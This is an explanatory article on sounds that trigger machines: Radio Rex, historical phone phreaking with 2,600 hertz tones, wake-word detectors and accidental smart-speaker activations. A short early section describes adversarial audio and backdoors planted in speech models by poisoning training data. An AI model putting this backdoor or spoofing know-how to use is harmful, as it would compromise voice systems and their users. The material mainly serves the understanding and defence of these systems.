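# Spoken and Musical Phrases as Triggers for Machines: Wake Words, Voice Passphrases, Hidden Commands and Audio Backdoors

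## How a sound can command a machine

An audio trigger is a sound pattern that makes a machine switch to a particular behaviour. It can be a spoken word, a tune, a whistle or a burst of noise that means nothing to a person. Engineers build triggers into products on purpose, such as the phrase that wakes a smart speaker. One of the earliest products with an audio trigger was a toy dog. Attackers have also found sounds that set off machines in ways their makers never intended, and researchers have shown that someone who can tamper with a speech model's training data can plant their own trigger.

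### Radio Rex

Radio Rex was a celluloid toy dog that jumped out of its kennel when somebody called its name. The textbook chapter *Brief History of Automatic Speech Recognition* dates the toy to the 1920s and suggests that it may have been the first machine to recognise speech to any significant degree. The chapter takes its account of the mechanism from a 1962 review paper. An electromagnet held the dog's iron base inside the kennel against a spring, and the current for the magnet ran through a metal bar that bridged two supports. Sound with enough energy around 500 hertz (500 vibrations a second) shook the bar and interrupted the current, so the magnet released the dog and the spring threw it out.

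The 500 hertz figure comes from the vowel. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequency bands, which give each vowel its character, and the lowest of these bands in "Rex" is around 500 hertz for many adult speakers. The R and the X played no part, so "bed" and "neck", which have the same vowel, should have worked about as well. According to the textbook chapter, many other words probably released the dog too, as did noises that were not speech. This was inferred from the mechanism, not tested, though it is hard to see how it could be wrong.

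Some toys of this kind were probably even less selective. Christian Berger's patent *Sound-operated circuit controller* (1922) describes a toy dog that comes out of its house at the sound of a call. The thin front wall of the house acts as a diaphragm, and a light pendulum hanging against it carries current across two pairs of contacts. Any sound strong enough to shake the wall breaks the circuit. Berger wired the two pairs in series, so that a gap at either one would release the dog, and claimed that this doubled the sensitivity. The patent mentions neither Rex nor 500 hertz, so it may cover a related toy rather than the famous one. A newspaper item, *Toy dog answers call*, describes a different design, in which a sharp noise makes a microphone in the kennel close a circuit instead of opening one. Both designs responded to loudness, though a child who shouted "Rex" could not have told that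 the dog wasn't responding to its name.

Machines rarely measure the actual phrase their makers had in mind, and much of the trouble with audio triggers comes from this mismatch. According to the textbook chapter, most later recognisers, like Rex, could not reject sounds outside their vocabulary.

### From sound to action

In a modern device, the path from a sound to an action has more steps. A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a changing voltage, and a converter measures that voltage, commonly 16,000 times a second in speech systems. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform.

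Software usually turns the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. To make one, the software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, for instance 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. It then applies a Fourier transform to each frame, which splits the frame into pure tones. For a frame of N measurements x₀, x₁, … xₙ₋₁ (with n = N), the energy at the k-th frequency is

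E(k) = | Σ xⱼ · e^(−2πi·jk/N) |², summed over j from 0 to N − 1,

where i is the square root of −1. A 25-millisecond frame holds 400 measurements, which puts the frequencies 16,000 / 400 = 40 hertz apart. In these terms Rex's metal bar responded to the energy around k = 12 and k = 13 (480 and 520 hertz) and to nothing else. A modern system has the whole range of frequencies, about a hundred times a second, and can use the consonants to tell "Rex" from "bed". In practice engineers also fade out the edges of each frame and merge neighbouring frequencies into broader bands. Some newer models skip the spectrogram and work on the waveform directly.

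The model then turns the spectrogram into scores for how well the sound fits "Rex", "lights off" or the voice of the account holder. Dag Spicer of the Computer History Museum (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, divides the history of such models into three periods. Early systems either compared speech with recorded templates, which they stretched or squeezed to fit the speaker's pace, or applied hand-written rules about language. Statistical methods followed, and then deep neural networks. A neural network gets its rule for "Rex" from training rather than from an engineer. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. Whoever supplies the examples therefore influences the rule, and nobody can easily work out the rule from the values.

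A model's output depends on its job. A wake-word detector produces a single score for one phrase. A speech recognizer produces text or one of a fixed set of commands. An audio language model, which takes in sound directly and not only a transcript, can answer in text or speech, and in some products it can also operate other software.

The last two steps are the decision and the action. The decision turns scores into a choice, either by picking the highest-scoring option or by checking whether one score passes a set threshold. The action is whatever the manufacturer has connected to that choice. A score of 0.8 might switch on a lamp in one product and release a payment in another, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the danger of a mistake unless one also knows what the machine does next.

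### Where a trigger's power comes from

A phrase can gain power over a machine in three ways, and they call for different defences.

The simplest way is by design. The maker picks a phrase, builds or trains the machine to detect it, and tells the customer what it is. "Alexa" is one such trigger, and "Rex" was another. Saying the phrase takes no skill, and the risk is that other people can say it too.

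The second way is discovery, in which the attacker leaves the machine as shipped and looks for a sound that produces the output they want. Such sounds exist because a model gives a score to every input, including sounds unlike anything in its training. Some of these score highly for a command even though a person would hear only music or hiss. An attacker with a copy of the model can use a computer to search for them, repeatedly making small changes to a recording and keeping those that raise the score. The result is called adversarial audio.

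In the third case, the attacker plants a backdoor in the model during training. A backdoored model behaves normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it does what the attacker chose. The attacker usually alters some of the training examples so that the model learns to respond to the trigger while also learning its ordinary task. The share of examples altered is called the poisoning rate. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output, and check whether accuracy on ordinary inputs has dropped. If it has not, a buyer who tests the model on ordinary speech will find nothing wrong.

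If the developer retrained the model from scratch on clean data, a planted trigger, or backdoor, would disappear because the model learned it from altered examples. The weakness that lets attackers discover adversarial audio would remain, although they might have to compute a new sound. A defender inspecting a model for a backdoor has to search all possible sounds for the particular one someone chose, perhaps a cough or a few notes, whereas adversarial audio has no single sound to find.

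### Starting to listen, and giving permission

Calling a toy dog is activation, in which a sound starts the machine doing something without establishing who made it. Opening a bank account by voice is authentication, in which the machine must establish that this person is allowed to do this thing. Confusing the two causes a good deal of harm, because a good activation phrase is short, public and easy for anyone to say, and has none of the properties that authentication needs.

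Spicer offers the cave door in the tale of Ali Baba, which opens to "Open Sesame", as possibly the earliest voice-activated device. The door is a weak authentication system because it checks the words and not the speaker, so Ali Baba only has to overhear the thieves once. Bell Laboratories' AUDREY of 1952 had the opposite limitation. According to Spicer, it recognised the digits zero to nine with 90% accuracy, but only when its inventor spoke them. This was a technical shortcoming, not a security feature, and engineers spent decades removing it. Spicer credits SPHINX-I, which Kai-Fu Lee developed in 1987, as the first system to recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Speaker independence was a great advance for dictation, but it also means that a good recogniser will take a command from anyone within range unless the maker adds a separate check.

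A passphrase is a spoken or sung phrase that a system checks before it gives access. The system can check the phrase's content, the speaker's voice, or both. If it checks the content, the phrase is a secret, which its owner can change but which becomes less secret each time they say it within earshot of someone. If it checks the voice, it performs speaker verification, which means deciding whether the speaker is who they claim to be. A voice is harder to guess than a word, but people give away samples of theirs in every phone call and can't replace it after a thief has copied it. Checking both helps less than one might hope, because a single recording of the right person saying the right phrase captures both. Playing such a recording to pass a check is called replay.

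### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Activation and authentication both end by comparing a sound's score, s, with a threshold, τ. The machine accepts the sound if s ≥ τ. A false acceptance occurs when the machine responds to a sound it should have ignored, as Rex did if he jumped at a cough. A false rejection occurs when it ignores a genuine call. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine calls with s < τ, and the false acceptance rate (or false positive rate) is the share of all other sounds with s ≥ τ. Raising τ can never reduce the false rejection rate or increase the false acceptance rate.

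Suppose a detector picks up 100 genuine calls and 10,000 other sounds in one week, and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Genuine calls missed | False rejection rate | Other sounds accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 100 | 2% | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 6 of 100 | 6% | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 25 of 100 | 25% | 1 of 10,000 | 0.01% |

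At 0.5 both rates are 2%, a value researchers call the equal error rate and often use to compare systems. Other sounds are so much more common than genuine calls that the device responds correctly 98 times and wrongly 200 times. At 0.7 it responds correctly 94 times and wrongly 20 times, which may be good enough for a toy. A door lock would need something nearer 0.9, which would reject its owner one time in four. The owner can try again, and if the two attempts fail independently, only about 6% of owners (0.25 × 0.25) fail twice. But a stranger also gets a second attempt, which roughly doubles the stranger's chance of being accepted.

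These rates hold only for the kinds of sound used in the test. An attacker looks for sounds that the system will accept. If one computed noise scores 0.95 every time it is played, a false acceptance rate of 0.01% offers no protection against it. A good recording of the owner is even harder to block, because it scores about as high as the owner does, and a threshold high enough to reject it would reject the owner too.

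### The song that crashed laptops

A sound can also change what a machine does even if the machine has no part meant to detect it. In *Janet Jackson had the power to crash laptop computers*, Raymond Chen (2022) retold a colleague's story from the Windows XP era. A large computer manufacturer found that the music video for Janet Jackson's "Rhythm Nation" crashed some of its laptops and some of its competitors' laptops. Playing the video on one laptop could also crash another laptop nearby.

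The cause was resonance, the tendency of an object to vibrate strongly at certain frequencies. The song contained one of the resonant frequencies of a type of hard drive that spun at 5,400 revolutions a minute. In Microsoft's *Janet Jackson had the power to crash laptop computers, follow-up* (2022), Chen explained that the vibration disturbed the drive long enough for an essential disk operation to fail, such as loading part of the Windows core. The operating system then stopped, though the drive itself did not crash. The follow-up also reports the musician Adam Neely's explanation that the song's video is tuned to an A of 450 hertz instead of the standard 440, which raises every note by about 2.3% and puts the song's energy at frequencies that most music uses less. Neely matched the song's low E to a published resonance of 2.5-inch laptop drives.

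The story has an official entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, but the entry adds little to the evidence. *CVE-2022-38392 Detail* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, appeared one day after Chen's first post and links to it. It describes a denial-of-service attack, which stops a machine from working, by someone physically close, and it names one Seagate drive as a reported product. NIST's evaluators could not list the affected products properly because too little information was public. Chen knows who the manufacturer was but has declined to name it. His colleague Dave Plummer tried to reproduce the crash with a full-sized drive, but its extra mass shifts and damps the resonance, so the test is weak evidence either way. The mechanism is plausible and the account is detailed, but it remains second-hand.

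Rex also worked by vibration, so it differs from the laptops in purpose rather than electronics. Its maker installed the metal bar to detect a sound and connected it to the spring, whereas the laptops' hard drive was there to store files. The drive had no score or threshold to adjust, and no list of accepted phrases from which the song could be removed.

Changing the weight of the drive or the way it sat in the chassis would have been expensive, so the manufacturer added a software filter that removed the offending frequencies from whatever the laptop played. The filter gave no protection when another machine played the song loudly enough. Microsoft's *Protecting Windows users from Janet Jackson's Rhythm Nation* (2025) traces the filter at least as far as Windows 7, when Microsoft began to require that users be able to switch off all such audio filters. Microsoft granted an exemption for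 this one after the manufacturer argued that switching it off could physically damage the computer. That claim was stronger than Chen's earlier view that the harm was probably not permanent.

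## The telephone network that obeyed a whistle

The US long-distance telephone network had detectors for one particular note at both ends of its lines, and the note travelled over the same circuits as callers' voices. From the 1950s into the 1980s, a caller who could produce that note could therefore take control of a long-distance line.

### Why the tone shared the line

Telephone exchanges, the offices that connect calls, have to signal to each other which number the caller wants, whether anyone has answered and when the call is over. On short lines they did this by switching a direct current on and off. But many trunks (the lines between exchanges) were too long for direct current, and others had no path for it, as Weaver and Newell explained in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (1954). An audible tone would pass over any line that was good enough for speech, so the Bell System, the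 AT&T group that ran most of the country's telephones, needed no extra bandwidth and no extra equipment along the route. Exchanges also rarely had to signal while people were talking, so the tones and speech seemed unlikely to interfere with each other.

A steady tone of 2,600 hertz meant that the trunk was idle, and no tone meant that it was in use. The tone had to mark idle trunks, because on busy ones it would have sounded throughout every conversation. Each end sent its own tone, so each exchange could tell whether the other end was idle or in use. Exchanges commonly sent the telephone number by multifrequency signalling, in which each digit was a pair of tones from a separate set of six.

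Bell's engineers knew that speech could set off the 2,600 hertz detector and went to some trouble to prevent it. Their main protection was "guard action". The receiver derived one voltage from the energy in a narrow band around 2,600 hertz and an opposing voltage from nearly everything else in the voice band. The result was a score of the kind described in the previous section:

s = V(signal) − V(guard)

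During a conversation, a relay operated if s stayed above a threshold for about 50 milliseconds. Speech usually has energy at many frequencies at once, so the guard voltage kept the relay from operating.

The engineers chose 2,600 hertz by experiment. They connected receivers tuned to five frequencies, from 800 to 2,600 hertz, to working trunks out of New York, and counted false alarms over about 20,000 calls for most of the frequencies. False alarms fell steeply as the frequency rose, so the engineers chose the highest frequency the lines could reliably carry. Vowels caused most of the false alarms, as they did with Radio Rex, and at 2,600 hertz the long e in "feet" caused over 90% of them. In another series of observations at 2,600 hertz, Weaver and Newell recorded 69 false alarms, of which 48 came from speech and two from an adult whistling.

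A whistle puts nearly all its energy at one frequency, leaving almost none elsewhere for the guard circuit to detect, so a well-pitched whistle scores about as high as the real tone. The receiver accepted a band between roughly 60 and 150 hertz wide, depending on loudness. At its widest, this allowed an error of about half a semitone either way, enough to accept the E near the top of a piano, at 2,637 hertz. Guard action was therefore a good defence against accidental triggering but did very little to stop people who were trying to set off the receiver.

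### What happened when a caller sounded the tone

People who explored the network in this way called themselves phone phreaks. A phreak began with an ordinary long-distance call to a free number, such as directory enquiries or a toll-free line. The two exchanges then went through different steps.

| On the line | Far exchange | Near exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The free number rings | Trunk in use, call connected to the free number | Call in progress to the free number |
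| The caller sounds 2,600 hertz | Treats the trunk as idle and drops the connection to the free number | No change |
| The caller stops the tone | Treats this as the start of a new call and waits for digits | No change |
| The caller sends digits as tones | Connects the new number | Call in progress to the free number |

The tone was the far exchange's only indication that the exchange at the caller's end had released the trunk. The far exchange could not distinguish a tone whistled by a person from one produced by a Bell oscillator.

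The near exchange did not react because it detected a hang-up by the current in the customer's own line, and that current was still flowing. Its tone receiver did not pick up the whistle either, because long trunks usually had a separate path for each direction. The receiver was on the incoming path, and the caller's whistle went out on the other. When the far exchange dropped the call, it did send its own idle tone back. But the tone tables in Weaver and Newell's article show the same signal for a telephone on the hook and for one that nobody has answered yet, so the near exchange was in the state it would have been in if the free number had kept ringing.

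Billing failed for the same reason. According to Washington State Magazine, the charge depended on a local switch that the tone did not affect. That switch had recorded the number the customer first dialled. The second number went down the trunk as sound and never reached the billing equipment. If the new party answered, the near exchange registered an answered call to the free number.

Ron Rosenbaum watched a phreak do this for a 1971 article in *Esquire*. In the passage, which appears in The Stacks Reader as *The Blue Box Is Introduced*, the man lets him hear a number ringing and then sounds the tone. The ringing stops, there is a short buzz, and the line goes quiet except for soft noise. This is what we would expect from the table for a trunk waiting for digits.

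### Whistlers and boxes

Joe Engressia, a blind boy with perfect pitch, found the tone when he was seven, though accounts of how he did so differ slightly. In Radiolab's *Long Distance*, he is dialling information in the mid-1950s when he hears a high note in the background and starts to whistle along. Bailey, in *Joe Engressia*, dates the discovery to 1957 and says the whistle cut off a recorded message. Either account would fit the mechanism, and neither involves any technical knowledge.

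The more famous story involves a toy whistle that came in packets of Cap'n Crunch in the 1960s and happened to produce 2,600 hertz when the user covered one of its two holes. John Draper took the nickname "Captain Crunch" from it. AT&T accepted this part of the legend. *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford in the company's magazine, describes him using the whistle to break into the network and make free calls.

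A whistle could free a trunk, and on older equipment a series of short bursts could replace the pulses of a dial. But newer exchanges used a pair of simultaneous notes for each digit, which a person can't easily whistle. To produce those pairs, a phreak needed an electronic device called a blue box.

The first blue box apparently began with an article that Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old engineering student at Washington State, found in a library in 1960. The article was *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (1960), by the Bell engineers C. Breen and C. A. Dahlbom. Washington State Magazine tells the story from Phil Lapsley's history *Exploding the Phone*. Barclay's first device made only the single tone, and it worked inconsistently because AT&T was converting to multifrequency digits. Within months he had a better one, in a metal case that happened to be blue. He was arrested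 the next summer and received a suspended sentence. An AT&T memo that Lapsley obtained describes Barclay's box as the first, which agrees with Gum and Oxford's statement that the first box the company found, in 1961, was blue.

In Slate's *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011), a reprint of Rosenbaum's article, a phreak called Gilbertson describes the publication of the frequencies in journals as the phone company's "one big mistake" and claims to have built a box within about twelve hours of reading them. Publication surely made boxes easier to build, but Engressia didn't need a journal, and a patient listener could have worked out a good deal of the rest because the signals were audible on the line. Orth, in *For Whom Ma Bell Tolls Not*, blamed the design, which sent the control signals over the same circuit as the conversation. A secret code would have had the same weakness as long as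 customers could hear it and play it back.

### Coins that beeped

Payphones used sound in a similar way. When a caller put in a coin, the phone sent beeps down the line, one for a nickel, two for a dime and five for a quarter. Equipment in the network counted the beeps to work out how much the caller had paid. Because the beeps shared the line with the caller's voice, a caller could imitate them with a pocket-sized device called a red box.

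The 2,600 hertz tone signaled the state of a line, whereas the payphone's beeps signaled that a coin had been deposited. The payphone did the difficult part, checking the coin, but reported the result in beeps that anyone with a tape recorder could copy. Playing the recording back was a replay attack, and the network could not distinguish it from the beeps for a real quarter.

Red boxes became more common in the 1990s, when the blue box was already in decline. Telephone companies fitted some handsets with filters that blocked the beeps. A more thorough solution was a payphone that tracked payments internally, so nothing counted the beeps a caller played into it. One such model replaced the beeping phones in Canada that decade.

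### Filters, scanners and arrests

According to digitalforensics.ch, telephone companies also began building filters into customers' lines to block blue-box tones such as 2,600 hertz. Without that tone, the far exchange never releases the trunk, so the attack fails at its first step. But the filter has to be on every line a phreak might call from, and it also removes a little of everyone's speech.

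Whether AT&T could have stopped most of the fraud this way is disputed. An unnamed phreak, interviewed in the company's magazine alongside Gum and Oxford's article, said that AT&T had equipment that would disable 95 to 98% of blue boxes but preferred to spend the money on security staff. He offered no evidence for those percentages. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, report that years of study had found no workable answer to the faults of tone signalling while exchanges were electromechanical. The two claims are compatible, because the phreak was talking only about blocking boxes, while Ritchie and Menard wanted to replace the whole system, which was slow and expensive as well as open to fraud.

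The other approach was to catch the people responsible. In the 1960s Bell Laboratories developed units that automatically scanned trunks for signs of fraud. Investigators also searched billing records for oddities such as very long calls to toll-free numbers. A directory enquiries call recorded as "answered" was a particularly good clue, because those calls normally sent back no such signal, which suggested that the caller had reached somewhere else. In a 1975 case, Pacific Telephone attached a counter for 2,600 hertz tones to a suspect's line, along with a tape recorder that ran for two minutes after each tone.

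Gum and Oxford report 160 arrests and 144 convictions in 1976, with 168 blue boxes seized. *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*, a newspaper report of the period from Papers Past, says that New York Telephone found some 35 boxes after installing newer equipment. It adds that much of the network still had no monitoring, and that people who kept their calls short and used payphones were hard to catch.

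Nobody knows how many calls the scanners missed. Gum and Oxford put provable losses from electronic devices at $1 million a year, out of about $27 million for all toll fraud, but concede that the true figure for devices might be many times greater. In Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday! Ron Rosenbaum and "The Secrets of the Little Blue Box"*, Rosenbaum says that an internal company memo estimated $50 million a year from phreaking alone. The estimates differ partly because of how losses are defined. A teenager who called a recorded weather forecast in Tokyo at night cost the company very little, and would probably not have made the call at full price.

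### A separate channel

The lasting fix was to take the control signals off the voice circuit. In May 1976 the Bell System linked exchanges in Madison and Chicago with Common Channel Interoffice Signaling, in which the computers that ran the exchanges sent each other data over a dedicated link. One link carried the signals for many trunks. If a caller whistled 2,600 hertz on one of these trunks, the person at the other end would hear it, but it would not control the trunk.

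A mechanical version of the idea went on trial in 1922, before the problem arose. J. S. Ryan and the same C. A. Dahlbom whose 1960 article Barclay had read describe it in a companion article to Ritchie and Menard's. It served 240 trunks between New York and Philadelphia and stayed in use through the 1940s. It did not spread widely because the machinery was expensive to maintain and few routes had enough trunks to justify it. The Bell System chose tone signalling because it cost less, and then built a national network around it.

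Speed, cost and the small number of signals available were bigger reasons for going back than fraud, which Ritchie and Menard mention in only half a sentence. A call that crossed several exchanges could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, mostly because of signalling, and the new system was expected to cut this to about two seconds where both ends had modern exchanges. If blue boxes had been the only problem, the company might well have kept paying investigators instead of changing the system.

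The new system needed exchanges under computer control, whereas the old signalling suited electromechanical switches and represented "a very large investment in existing plant", as Ritchie and Menard put it. The plan in 1978 was to cover about 80% of the trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985, and each trunk stayed vulnerable until the companies converted it. According to ProjectMF, a working simulation of the old network, the general changeover came in the early 1990s. Many international circuits also still used tones in the voice band, and phreaks in Europe were exploiting them in the early 1990s.

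Separating the signals from the voice circuit also removed a useful check. When the digits travelled over the voice circuit, their arrival proved that it worked. With a separate channel, two exchanges could set up a call over a trunk that carried no sound, so the engineers had to add a test of the voice circuit.

Sharing one signalling system among many trunks also meant that a single fault could do more damage. On 15 January 1990 AT&T's long-distance network failed for nine hours. Sterling, in *Crashing The System*, puts the number of uncompleted calls at some 70 million, though other estimates are lower. BTW Media traces the failure to a software update meant to speed up access to backup signalling links, and reports that AT&T steadied the network by suspending traffic on those links. The fault was a programming error, not a flaw in the principle of separating signalling from speech. Tone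 signalling had also been prone to shared failures, since a broken cable system could remove the tone from many trunks at once and seriously disrupt an exchange.

The separation worked because callers had never needed to control a trunk. They dialled a number, and the near exchange routed and billed the call. Everything after that was conversation, which the network could safely ignore. A voice assistant takes commands from any sound in the room and can't ignore speech in the same way, because speech is the only way its owner can operate it. Its designers can move some decisions elsewhere, for example by requiring a button press before a payment, but if they moved all of them, the user could no longer control it by voice.

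## How wake words work and who can set them off

A voice assistant has to accept commands from sound in the room, so manufacturers use a wake word to limit when it does. This is a publicly known phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", that makes the device start listening for a command. Until then, the device analyses sound only to find that phrase. According to Amazon, an Echo speaker sends a request to the company's servers only after it detects the wake word or someone presses its button. If a device mistakes another sound for its wake word, it may therefore send part of a private conversation to the manufacturer.

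### A small detector and a larger one

A wake-word detector has to run all day, which would drain a phone's battery if the main processor did the work. Apple's 2017 article *Hey Siri* describes splitting the work between two processors. A low-power processor runs a small neural network continuously. When that network's score passes a threshold, the main processor wakes up and scores the same sound with a larger network. In the first version, both networks had five hidden layers, with 32 units per layer in the small one and 192 in the large one, so the large network had 36 times as many connections between neighbouring hidden layers.

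Both stages compute their scores in the same way. The network takes in about 20 frames of sound at a time, each covering about 0.01 seconds. For each frame it estimates how likely each of about 20 classes of sound is. Most of these classes are the beginnings, middles and ends of the speech sounds in "Hey Siri", and the others cover silence and all other speech. The detector then checks whether the right sounds came in the right order. For each position i in the phrase and each frame t, it keeps a running score:

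F(i, t) = max[ s(i) + F(i, t − 1), m(i − 1) + F(i − 1, t − 1) ] + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the logarithm of the network's estimate for the i-th sound at time t. The first option in the brackets applies when the speaker is still on the same sound, and the second when the speaker has just moved on from the previous one. Apple derived the adjustments s and m from how long people usually spend on each sound. The score for the last position peaks just after someone has said the whole phrase, whether quickly or slowly. Unlike Radio Rex, which a single vowel could set off, this detector requires the whole sequence of sounds.

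The small detector has a permissive threshold and the large one a strict threshold because their mistakes have different consequences. If the small detector misses a genuine call, the large one never scores it. A false alarm from the small detector uses a little battery power, but the large one can still reject it.

Apple also added a second chance. When a score falls just short of the normal threshold, the system becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, so repeating the phrase will probably work. The Apple Watch's battery is too small for the two-stage design, so the watch uses a single medium-sized detector that runs only after the wearer raises a wrist. This saves power and presumably prevents many false alarms, because the detector is off for most of the day.

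### Checking who spoke

A phone that responds to "Hey Siri" from anyone will also respond to the owner's colleagues. On personal devices Apple therefore added a speaker check after the larger detector. During set-up the owner says five phrases, and the phone turns each into a speaker vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. In its 2018 article on personalising the feature, Apple explained that the phone compares each new "Hey Siri" with the stored vectors u₁ to uₙ by averaging the cosines of the angles between them:

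score = (1/n) · Σ (v · uₖ) / (|v| |uₖ|)

The phone wakes if the score exceeds a threshold. It then adds the vector v to the owner's profile, until the profile holds 40 vectors. This helps the phone recognise the owner in a noisy kitchen or with a morning voice. But if the phone accepts too many strangers early on, their voices become part of the profile and the check gets worse.

With Apple's best speaker model, the complete system missed 5.2% of the owners' calls and accepted 3.2% of the "Hey Siri"s that other people said. That acceptance rate is low enough to spare people some annoyance, but the system would be poor proof of identity. It also produced about one false alarm a month from speech that did not contain the phrase. Apple based this estimate on 2,800 hours of podcasts and other audio, which is slightly under four months, so it probably rests on about four false alarms.

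In 2023, Apple's iOS 17 began to accept "Siri" instead of "Hey Siri", and the shorter phrase is easier to confuse with ordinary speech. Apple describes a design with a further check that analyses both the wake word and the request.

| Stage | Sound it analyses | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Small always-on detector | Everything the microphone picks up | Whether this might be the phrase |
| Larger checker | The possible phrase | Whether it is the phrase |
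| Speaker check, on personal devices | The phrase, then the phrase and the request | Whether the owner said it |
| Whole-utterance check | The phrase and the request | Whether the speech was meant for Siri |

The last check uses three kinds of evidence. The first is the number of competing transcriptions, since background noise and stray conversation tend to produce many and a clear request produces few. The second is the sound itself, which may differ when someone is addressing a device rather than talking across the room. The third is the wording, since "what time is it?" is a plausible request and "let's go grab lunch" is not. In Apple's 2017 design, the server made a similar late check, and if it recognised "Hey Seriously" it signalled the phone to go back to sleep. Newer devices can do all of this themselves, so they can catch a mistake before any sound leaves the phone.

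### The arithmetic of one false wake a week

Apple's developers wanted to measure false-alarm rates as low as one a week. Suppose a detector makes ten decisions a second. In a week it makes

10 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 6,048,000 decisions,

so one false wake a week allows an error rate of 1 / 6,048,000, or about 1.7 errors in ten million decisions. A false acceptance rate of 0.01% per decision would wake the device about 600 times a week.

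Apple's detector produces a new score every 0.01 seconds, which lowers the allowance to about 1.7 errors per hundred million scores. But neighbouring scores depend on nearly the same sound, so one misheard phrase produces a run of high scores rather than a single error. Apple therefore counts false alarms per hour. It still measures missed calls as a percentage, so the two kinds of error have no common unit. As Apple points out, the detector has no equal error rate.

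Such low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. A week has 168 hours, so a detector that raises one false alarm a week would raise only about six in a thousand hours of test audio. This is why Apple tested on thousands of hours of recordings.

### What wakes a smart speaker by mistake

Researchers can measure false alarms without access to the detector, because most smart speakers switch on a light when they wake. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each indicator. They played day-long samples of television series, news broadcasts and speech recordings, each sample twice. Whenever a smart speaker lit up, they replayed that passage ten times to see if it would wake the device again. Two reviewers then discarded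 every case in which someone had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

The table gives the triggers they found in 13 days of English-language audio.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana, Hey Cortana | 198 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | "a lesson", a car horn |
| Computer | 80 | "commuter", "Utah" |
| Amazon | 67 | a ringing phone |
| Echo | 43 | "Eddard" |
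| OK Google, Hey Google | 23 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 9 | "a city" |

The Alexa speaker had nearly eight triggers per 24 hours of audio, though few homes have people talking on television all day. The horn and the phone were the only triggers that weren't speech, and six hours of environmental noise without speech or music woke none of the speakers. About three-quarters of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of the ten replays, so most were repeatable. Schönherr and colleagues add that Dubois and colleagues, who played 134 hours of television to smart speakers at about the same time, got similar results. The counts describe the products of 2020, and manufacturers have updated their models since then.

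Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all ran a second, more powerful check for the wake word in the cloud, so a lit indicator does not mean that the manufacturer received a long recording. On an Echo, a trigger that the cloud rejected still uploaded one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the cloud also accepted the trigger, the speaker could upload ten seconds or more. Roughly half of the accidental triggers passed the cloud check, judging by how long the light stayed on. Cortana was the exception. Its speaker had by far the most false alarms, but Microsoft's cloud accepted only 8 of 197.

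The researchers also gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo. Its model for detecting "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. The Echo scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1 and woke if the score was above 0.57. While it was playing music or handling a call, the threshold fell to 0.43, presumably because its own sound made the user harder to detect. The researchers confirmed that this Echo sent microphone audio to Amazon only when its light was on. Of the other speakers, only Xiaomi's seemed to upload near misses without switching on the light.

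To predict which words would cause confusion, the researchers counted how many speech sounds one would have to change to turn a word into the wake word:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of sounds substituted, deleted and inserted, N is the total number of sounds, and s, d and i are weights. The researchers had ten synthetic voices say 50,000 English words and fitted the weights to the words that woke a speaker. The best values were 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and only 0.24 for an insertion. A phrase could therefore wake the speaker despite many extra sounds, as long as it contained most of the sounds in the wake word. This fits the finding that "fresh parmesan" woke the "Amazon" speaker. The refined measure, which also gave each speech sound its own weight, worked fairly well for "Computer". Of the 100 words it ranked closest, 32 woke the speaker, compared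 with 17 when every change counted equally.

The choice of wake word matters, but length is only one factor. "Hey Cortana" had fewer triggers than "Cortana" in the word test, but the short word "Echo" had fewer than either, probably because few common English words resemble it. These results don't carry over to other languages. In Mandarin, *dàgē* ("big brother") often woke the "Echo" speaker, and German weather forecasts set off "Amazon" speakers because they often include "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"). The researchers recommended wake words of two words, since saying "Hey" takes almost no effort. Three years later, Apple instead made "Hey" optional, which left more false triggers for its later checks to catch.

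In 2019, news reports revealed that people working for the manufacturers listened to some of the recordings to transcribe them. Apple users filed a class action that year over private conversations that Siri had recorded after waking by mistake. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and a federal judge in California approved the settlement in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated Apple might owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial. Payments began in January 2026, and OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* says that Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019.

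Apple denies wrongdoing, and the case never went to trial, so no court established how often Siri woke by mistake or what happened to the recordings. Payments averaged about $8 per device, according to Particle.news' *Apple Sends Siri Settlement Payments as Google Seeks Approval*, which also reported that Google was awaiting court approval of a separate $68 million settlement.

### When a broadcast contains the wake word

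In April 2017, an actor in a Burger King television advertisement said "OK Google" and asked about the Whopper. Smart speakers around the country looked up the burger's ingredients, as VentureBeat later recalled. The detectors had worked correctly, because the actor had said the wake word, so a stricter threshold or a better model of how "OK Google" sounds would not have helped.

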